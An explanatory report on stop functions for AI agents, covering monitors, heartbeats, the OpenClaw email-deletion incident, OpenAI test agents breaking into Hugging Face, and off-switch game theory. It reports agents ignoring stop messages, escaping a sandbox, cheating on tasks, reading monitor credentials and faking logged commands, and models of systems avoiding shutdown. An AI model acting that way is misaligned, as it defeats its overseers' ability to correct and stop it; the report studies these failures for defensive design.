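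To stop one agent, a company must be able to tell it apart from the others. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If five agents share a login, revoking it stops all five.

A switch for all agents is still necessary when staff can't tell which one is at fault, or when the fault lies in a model that many agents share. The Machinery Regulation takes an intermediate approach for machines that work together, whose stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. If the bank took the same approach, stopping the loan agent would also stop its sub-agents and mail queue but leave the fraud screening running.

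### Automatic triggers and heartbeats

Software can trigger a stop by comparing an agent's behaviour with set thresholds. Sherlock suggests sending all tool calls through a gateway that checks for sudden jumps in the call rate, unusually large data requests and repeated permission denials. These signs are easy to count and do not depend on how the agent explains itself. But an agent that sends wrong letters at its usual speed shows none of them.

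A second AI model can look for less obvious problems. Axios reports that OpenAI uses one to monitor an agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and alert staff to behaviour that appears dangerous. If staff do not identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI's stated goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

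The rule at least makes halting the default when staff remain unsure. But in thirty minutes, the bank's loan agent could send another 300 letters while an officer investigated. The bank would do better to have the alert halt the agent immediately and let the officer decide whether to resume. A false alarm would then delay the letters, which is usually less harmful than 300 disclosures of personal data.

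Monitors of this kind miss a lot. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring reliably detected only eight of the attacks and never caught 20 others. These attacks were presumably harder to spot than ordinary faults, but the result is a reason not to treat a monitor as the only trigger.

A stop function can use a heartbeat, which lets the agent act only while a control server keeps renewing its permission. If the renewals cease, the agent stops, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The Machinery Regulation requires something similar of remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation.

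The control server might renew the loan agent's permission every ten seconds, and the software in front of the tools might block all calls after three missed renewals. At 2 calls a second, the agent could make at most 60 calls after its last renewal, even if staff had lost contact with the server it runs on. An access token that expires after 30 seconds unless renewed has a similar effect. The check has to run outside the agent's loop, since a faulty loop might skip it.

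A heartbeat causes some unnecessary halts. If 1% of renewals fail at random, three in a row fail about once in a million attempts. Each agent needs 8,640 renewals a day, so a bank with 1,000 agents would have about nine unnecessary halts a day. Waiting for six missed renewals instead of three would almost eliminate them, but would double the calls an agent could make before halting, from 60 to 120. Real network faults tend to affect many agents at once, so the bank must also expect all of them to halt together, some in the middle of a task.

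A working heartbeat shows only that the control server is running, and the person responsible may be away. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. A provider could copy this by letting the agent act only while an officer is logged in to the monitoring screen.

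### A safe state for unfinished work

A halt can interrupt an agent between two steps that belong together. For example, when the customer-service agent refunds 40 euros for a broken parcel, it records the refund as approved, instructs the payment system to transfer the money, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. If a halt comes just after the transfer, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so the agent may pay again after a restart.

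The shop can deal with the interrupted refund in three ways:

- **Finish.** The stop function marks the order as refunded and sends the email before it ends the process. This takes a second or two and leaves nothing for staff to repair, provided that the refund was correct.
- **Roll back.** If the halt comes before the transfer, the stop function withdraws the approval, and the order is as it was before. Many databases support this directly by grouping several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The method does not work for the transfer, which has left the shop's own systems.
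- **Compensate.** After a wrong transfer, the shop takes a new action to offset the old one, for example by asking the customer to return the money. Both actions remain on record, and the attempt may fail if the customer refuses.

Whether to finish a refund that is under way when someone halts the agent depends on why they halted it. Finishing is sensible if the agent had become slow, but not if it was paying the wrong customers. The stop function usually has no information about the reason, so a cautious design finishes only harmless steps, such as updating the shop's own records, and leaves payments and messages for an employee to check. Ordinary software should handle this process because the model's judgement may be what failed.

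Two precautions make any of these methods easier. The software can log each payment before and after making it, so that an employee can check any payment that has only the first entry. It can also give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject a second transfer with the same number. The restarted agent could then retry a refund without paying it twice.

An orderly halt needs a time limit, as in stop category 1, where the power goes off once the machine has stopped. The shop might give the agent ten seconds to finish or roll back its work, then block everything. Waxell instead advertises an immediate stop with "no graceful shutdown". This is better when each further second does serious harm, but it leaves unfinished work for later, so the log has to remain available after the halt.

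If an agent mistakenly emails out an applicant's credit record, none of the three methods can undo the disclosure. A safe state then means only that no further emails go out.

### Stop options in 30 agent products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the developers of 30 widely used agents disclose about them. As of 31 December 2025, the products were 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. The index has 45 fields for each product, including one on emergency stops.

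The 2025 AI Agent Index lists a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products it covers. It lists none for four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, although these agents can carry out tasks autonomously. Some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment.

Other findings are relevant to whether anyone would use a stop function in time. After sending a task, users of Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent cannot easily intervene until the agent finishes. On six company platforms, an event such as an incoming email can start an agent that then works without human involvement. Twelve products either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

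Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents. A missing entry may therefore mean only that a company has not described its stop function. A documented stop function may also fail to halt sub-agents or queued work. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

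The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it contains little about specialised hiring or lending products. It still matters to their providers, because some will build on a general platform. A company that builds a hiring agent on a platform whose only switch stops all agents will probably have to add a switch for that one agent, since its customers' recruiters cannot be expected to shut down every agent to stop one.

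### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini that was sorting her email. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). The agent had done well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it began deleting emails without asking.

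Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Yue repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop, but the deletions continued. She published screenshots of these messages. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her post of 23 February, in which she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but this promise is also only text and does not restrict what the agent can do.

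The evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry refers only to an attempt to delete them. The cause is also uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that her large inbox had triggered context compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of an agent's nearly full context with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits an instruction, the model continues without it. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

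Compaction could explain why the agent ignored the original instruction, but it explains less well why it ignored the stop messages, which were new. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked through its list, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. In both cases, stopping the agent depended on the model receiving a message and acting on it. Yue could send instructions from her phone, but she had no stop function there that would end the process or block the deletions.

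A user can send a stop command through a chat window, provided that the chat software carries it out rather than the model. A developer can program the software to recognise the word "stop" and end the agent's loop before the model receives the message. A provider can test this by replacing the model with a dummy program that requests one deletion after another and ignores all messages. If "stop" still ends the deletions, the stop function does not depend on the model.

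Other layers could also have protected the inbox. If the agent had only had permission to read emails, it could have suggested deletions but not made them. A rule outside the model could have held each deletion for approval or limited deletions to ten an hour. If the agent used an access token that Yue could revoke through her email account, she could have cut off its access from her phone, though perhaps with some delay.

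404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". If compaction was the cause, a small inbox could never have revealed the fault. The mistake is still easy to make, because weeks of good results on a small inbox seem like solid evidence. A provider testing a high-risk agent under Article 9 should therefore use realistic amounts of data and test the stop function during a long task as well as at the start of a short one.

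### Do triggers have to be known in advance?

One objection to kill switches, which holds for automatic triggers, is that someone must foresee the events that should set them off. The bank can program the agent to halt if it sends 50 letters in a minute, but this will not catch a polite letter that gives the wrong reason for a rejection. Anomaly detection weakens the objection a little because it requires a description of normal behaviour instead of a list of faults, but it still misses any harm that looks normal in the chosen measurements.

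The objection does not hold for manual stops. Yue could see that something was wrong without a rule about inboxes, and a working stop button on her phone would have saved many of the emails.

A manual stop depends on someone noticing the problem. Yue happened to be watching when the agent deleted emails, and deletions are easy to see. A loan officer who never reads the outgoing letters won't notice a wrong one until an applicant complains. The people in charge also need clear guidance on when to act, which Knight Capital's technology staff lacked. A provider need not predict the exact fault, but must decide beforehand who may halt the agent, which signs justify halting it, and what happens to unfinished work.

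A heartbeat can help by limiting the agent's working hours to those of its overseers. The bank could require the duty officer to activate the agent's permission at the start of a shift and let it lapse at the end. The officer might still overlook a wrong letter, but the agent would no longer send letters at three in the morning, when nobody is there to check them.

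## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: agents nobody knew to stop

A company may fail to use a working stop function because it doesn't know its agents are doing harm. This happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have ended the tests, but it didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

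Two reports published on 26 August describe the events. OpenAI's technical report covers its own systems and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the agents' messages and transcripts, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The attack and its scale

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 have never been solved by any model. Many agents responded by looking for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board, gained access to the internet and concluded that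 Hugging Face might hold useful material.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the same month. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

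| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
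| 19 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the reconstruction's daily counts, which add up to about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions failed.

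### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the break-in. The company then tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. It attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and wrote that it did not know which model the system used. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

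Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials. It had no way to stop the agents, which ran on another company's computers, and it did not know whom to ask.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It controlled the agents and held transcripts in which they discussed the attack openly, but it had concentrated its monitoring of model reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.)

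OpenAI and Hugging Face put their evidence together on 20 July. While investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

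In its announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had detected the break-in first. OpenAI recognised the break-in as the work of its own agents only after the two companies compared findings.

### How long detection, attribution and halting took

An agent's operator has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out which agents are responsible (attribution) and end their activity (halting). The times in OpenAI's report allow an estimate of the delay at each step. The table starts from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server.

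| Step | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the break-in | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July at the latest | At most about 3 days |
| OpenAI receives an alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins to stop the test | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |

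OpenAI's delay before the alert was about 36 times as long as the delay between the alert and the first halts. If the alert had come at 04:38 on 11 July and the response had taken as long as it actually did, OpenAI would have begun stopping the agents at 10:12. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, almost six hours later.

The five and a half hours between the alert and the first halts were still too long. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. An agent that can reach the monitoring system could disable it, so a fast halt matters more for such an agent than for one that only sends letters.

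OpenAI first traced the alert to ExploitGym runs, which was enough to halt them, and only later learned of the link to Hugging Face. An operator can therefore stop an agent once it knows which one is misbehaving, even if it doesn't yet know the full extent of the harm. Hugging Face needed to know about the link, because until 20 July it could not tell whether the attacker would return.

Labels that name an agent's operator would help outsiders trace the agent's actions, but only if the agent cannot avoid the labels. These agents worked through other people's accounts and servers, so a label on OpenAI's own connections might never have reached Hugging Face. For an ordinary agent, a contact address would be simpler and provide much of the same benefit. A bank could print one on every letter its loan agent sends, so that someone who receives the wrong data can reach an employee with the authority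 to stop the agent.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's staff had seen its agents misbehave weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the board to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

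On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI had therefore detected the suspicious activity and identified its source, but it had not decided to halt the agents. The test probably made that decision harder, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and suspicious network activity can look like part of the exercise. Like Knight Capital, OpenAI lacked a rule written beforehand for when to halt. Such a rule could have required a halt as soon as agents reached outside the test environment, whatever they were trying to achieve.

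A week later, OpenAI did intervene. The agents' activity had overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

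According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the message board mattered. They treated the incident as a software flaw, although the agents that had looked for that flaw would probably look for another. A provider needs a condition for restarting an agent as well as one for stopping it. When the agent's own behaviour caused the problem, fixing the last flaw is not enough to justify a restart.

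### Which stops ended the activity

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, during the attack, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including those that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended them, but do not know which. OpenAI was still unaware of the attack, so the stoppage can't have been a deliberate response to it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply but did not end, because other agents were still running. Hugging Face locked them out the next day by closing off its own systems.

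OpenAI's deliberate stops came after that and worked at several levels:

- **The test.** On 19 July, responders began to end the active ExploitGym runs. By the next day they had blocked new ones from starting.
- **What the agents had left behind.** On 20 July, responders ended six programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.
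- **The network.** The same day, OpenAI initially cut all outgoing connections from the affected test environment.
- **The model.** By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of internal research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, together with models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

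OpenAI began stopping the test within hours but needed ten days to find every running version of the model family. The last version received little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it. A company can halt every copy of a model only if it keeps a complete list of where the model runs, including experiments that few people use.

The clean-up was necessary because an agent's effects can persist after the agent is stopped. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, regained administrator access to an internal service with material that earlier agents had left there. Ending the earlier agents had not removed this material, which is a practical reason to treat credentials and stored files as layers of the stop function.

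### The Medicare portal access

A second case involving OpenAI took longer to come to light. The incident, on 18 June 2026, involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September.

OpenAI learned of the access in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the day. The report followed 10 to 40 days later, 84 days after the access. Even a halt ordered on the first day of August would have come more than six weeks after the access.

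Notification can add a separate delay. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, but did not inform the Australian government until at least ten days after learning of the access. Even if the agent is stopped immediately, an affected organisation may still need to search its records, replace credentials or warn people. A provider's emergency plan should therefore name the person who informs outsiders and set a deadline for doing so, separate from the decision to stop the agent.

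### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests of its most capable models, and wants it to cover every use of a model with access to tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour and fall under the 30-minute rule described earlier. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

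The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June if the alert had been severe enough to trigger it. Because the activity was real, staff could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm and would have been expected to pause. On that day, they were free to decide that a real problem did not require a halt.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even the slow response of 19 July would have been fast enough. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

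OpenAI now requires high-risk test code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. It is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or test. It is also writing rules on which signs require escalation and who may pause an activity or approve its restart. These rules address the failures of June and early July more directly than better monitoring does.

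Some of the weakness came from the test conditions. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The figure is preliminary and comes from the company. Still, a provider that removes safeguards to measure what a model can do needs stronger outside limits during the test than for the finished product.

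### What METR could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which the researchers did not notice for a while. The researchers had no specific evidence that the agents lied to them, but could not rule it out. They also could not question the research model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

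The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern different logs, but they leave some doubt about any stop function that relies on an agent's recorded tool calls. A log from the receiving service, such as the mail server, would be a useful second source.

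The agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions that matter for a stop function: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI investigated it and whether the planned changes would prevent another incident. Wijk and his co-authors had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

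The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want a full investigation to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. This could take weeks or months. Until someone does this work, the evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem comes mainly from OpenAI.

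### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Article 9 did not govern these agents. OpenAI was running them in an internal test and had not placed them on the EU market as a high-risk system. Annex III also does not list tests of hacking ability as a high-risk use, and the duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but this probably did not make the test a real-world one, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and OpenAI had intended a closed test.

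The dispute is mainly about the separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. This supports the view that providers must also manage the risks of internal tests.

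Critics of that view can point out that Article 2(8) expressly mentions models, and that a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. The internal research model is a strong example for them, since OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case, because a model already on the market does not obviously become excluded again when its developer tests it again.

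Other critics may accept that the exclusion is the law but object to its result. Agents can harm outsiders during a test, as happened to Hugging Face, and a developer may run its most capable models internally for months before any release. The Commission's reading would narrow this gap for models with systemic risk, but it would not make Article 9 apply during testing.

The same gap affects ordinary high-risk systems. A company that tests a hiring agent in a closed environment must record the results in its risk file before release, but Article 9 does not regulate what the agent does during the test. If someone connects the agent to a real mailbox by mistake, it can send rejections to real applicants. Data protection law would apply to those emails, and the company would need a working stop function well before release.

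## Whether an AI system has reason to accept being switched off: the off-switch game

The stop functions described so far act on an agent from outside, and they are easier to rely on if the agent has no reason to work against them. An AI system that pursues a goal may have such a reason even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues, uses a small mathematical model to find out when a system would do better, by its own calculation, to leave the switch alone. It concludes that this depends on how well people judge and how unsure the system is about what they want.

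### Act, switch off or wait

The game has two players, a person and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot is considering one action, and U is the value of that action to the person. U is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The robot's aim is to get her as much value as possible, but it does not know U and can only assign probabilities to its possible values. It has three choices:

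- **Act.** The robot carries out the action without asking, for example after disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, which is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The robot proposes the action and lets the person decide. The result is worth U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore produces the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

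E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

Suppose a bank's loan agent has prepared a batch of letters. The letters may contain the wrong data, so the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that sending them is worth +10 and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

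| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is exactly the harm that the loan officer prevents by stopping the bad batches.

Waiting has an advantage only because her decision carries information about U. If a coin toss decided whether the letters went out, waiting would be worth 1, and the agent would do better to send them without asking, which is worth 2.

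### Human error and the system's certainty

Now suppose the officer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the letters are good or bad. She lets good letters through with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than the 2 from acting only while the error rate e is below 0.4. It is worth 5 at an error rate of 10%, and 1 at 50%, the same as the coin toss. If the officer instead approves everything out of habit, she is wrong only about the bad letters. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

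Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

The incentive to wait also shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. In the loan example, let p be the probability it assigns to the letters being good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. For any p of at least one half, waiting is therefore better than acting only if e, the officer's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the probability the agent assigns to being wrong if it acts.

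| Probability that the letters are good | Acting | Waiting, if the officer never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No error rate |

In the last row, the agent gains nothing by waiting even if the officer never makes mistakes, and if there is any chance she will make one, acting is better.

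The paper derives a more general formula for a system whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that she overrules the system's best guess. The first term of Δ grows with the system's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track U. The second term is what the system would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

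A developer should not simply make the system as uncertain as possible, because a system that exaggerates its uncertainty makes worse choices. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew when the system had more actions to choose from. A loan agent that treated every letter as equally likely to be right or wrong would wait for the officer every time and save her little work.

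### Corrigibility and wrong beliefs

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which they called corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions: a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The robot in the off-switch game meets the first condition only while it calculates that waiting is better.

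Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this calculation may be wrong in exactly the cases where people need the switch. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a framework in which a system learns what a person values from her behaviour. Suppose the agent in the loan example is overconfident and puts the probability of good letters at 99% when it is really 60%, and the officer errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it sends the letters, although acting is really worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

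Carey's example is a programming error. In one of his games, the system has a 10% chance of having a reward function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) with a plus and a minus sign swapped. In half of those cases, it takes a path that loses the person 50. This happens in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most she can gain from any game is 2. A shutdown instruction does not help if the system decides whether to follow it, because the faulty formula scores the harmful path highest.

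The result changes if the software forces the system to obey a shutdown order. The person can order a safe action and then order a shutdown. A correct system takes the safe action, which is worth 1. A faulty one ignores the first order but has to shut down, which is worth 0. On average she gains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route on which nobody can order it to shut down, it takes that route and she faces the large loss again.

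One proposed remedy is to give the system a reward for shutting down equal to what it expects to gain by continuing, so that it is indifferent between the two. Carey finds that a simple version of this fails easily. The system lets people shut it down if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the switch's computing resources for something else. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an earlier method from Soares and colleagues had a similar limit, since it could at best make a system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

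"The Off-Switch Game" warns that an overconfident system will be hard to correct, and it leaves the effect of wrong models to later work. Carey's disagreement with it is about how much designers can get right. To keep the game's guarantee, designers would have to make the system suitably uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers computationally intractable. His objection is especially strong for a stop function, since people mostly use one after something in the system has already gone wrong.

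### Private information

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that the robot may then do best by avoiding the off switch, even when it shares the person's goals and has no false beliefs, and the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant receives a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

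| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average over all four cases.

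They do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code. Running the older code can do little harm, with a payoff of +3 or −1. When asked about the newer code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for a payoff of 0 or +5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best possible arrangement, even though the assistant bypasses the person half the time.

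One remedy is for the assistant to tell her everything it has observed. If it can do that, it can always leave the decision to her. However, Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases, giving the person more information, or the system less, makes the system defer less often. A limited message from the system can have the same effect.

An approval screen on a real agent is a limited message of this kind. A loan officer may see a one-line request from an agent that has read a 50-page application. Showing her the relevant documents will usually improve her decisions, but the proofs don't guarantee that it also gives the agent more reason to wait. A company can avoid the problem by requiring approval whatever the agent calculates. In the file example, this would reduce the average value by 0.75, which seems acceptable where a wrong action could crash a hospital's computers or expose someone's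 finances.

### Thornley's theorems and his proposed solution

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approaches the question without assuming that the system tries to serve anyone. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some apparently harmless conditions, such as having preferences that do not change with the list of available options:

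1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

An agent whose only goal is to send letters will send 50 more if it keeps running and none if someone presses the off button. It expects a 30% chance of that happening, so if it leaves the button alone, it will send 35 letters on average. If it can reduce the chance to 10%, the average rises to 45. Even if the time spent interfering lowers that average by five letters, the agent will send 40, which is still more than 35.

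Thorstad accepts the proofs but thinks they overlook how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may prefer to drop it once told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also consider disobedience worse in itself. Thornley's conditions exclude this second effect by assuming that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

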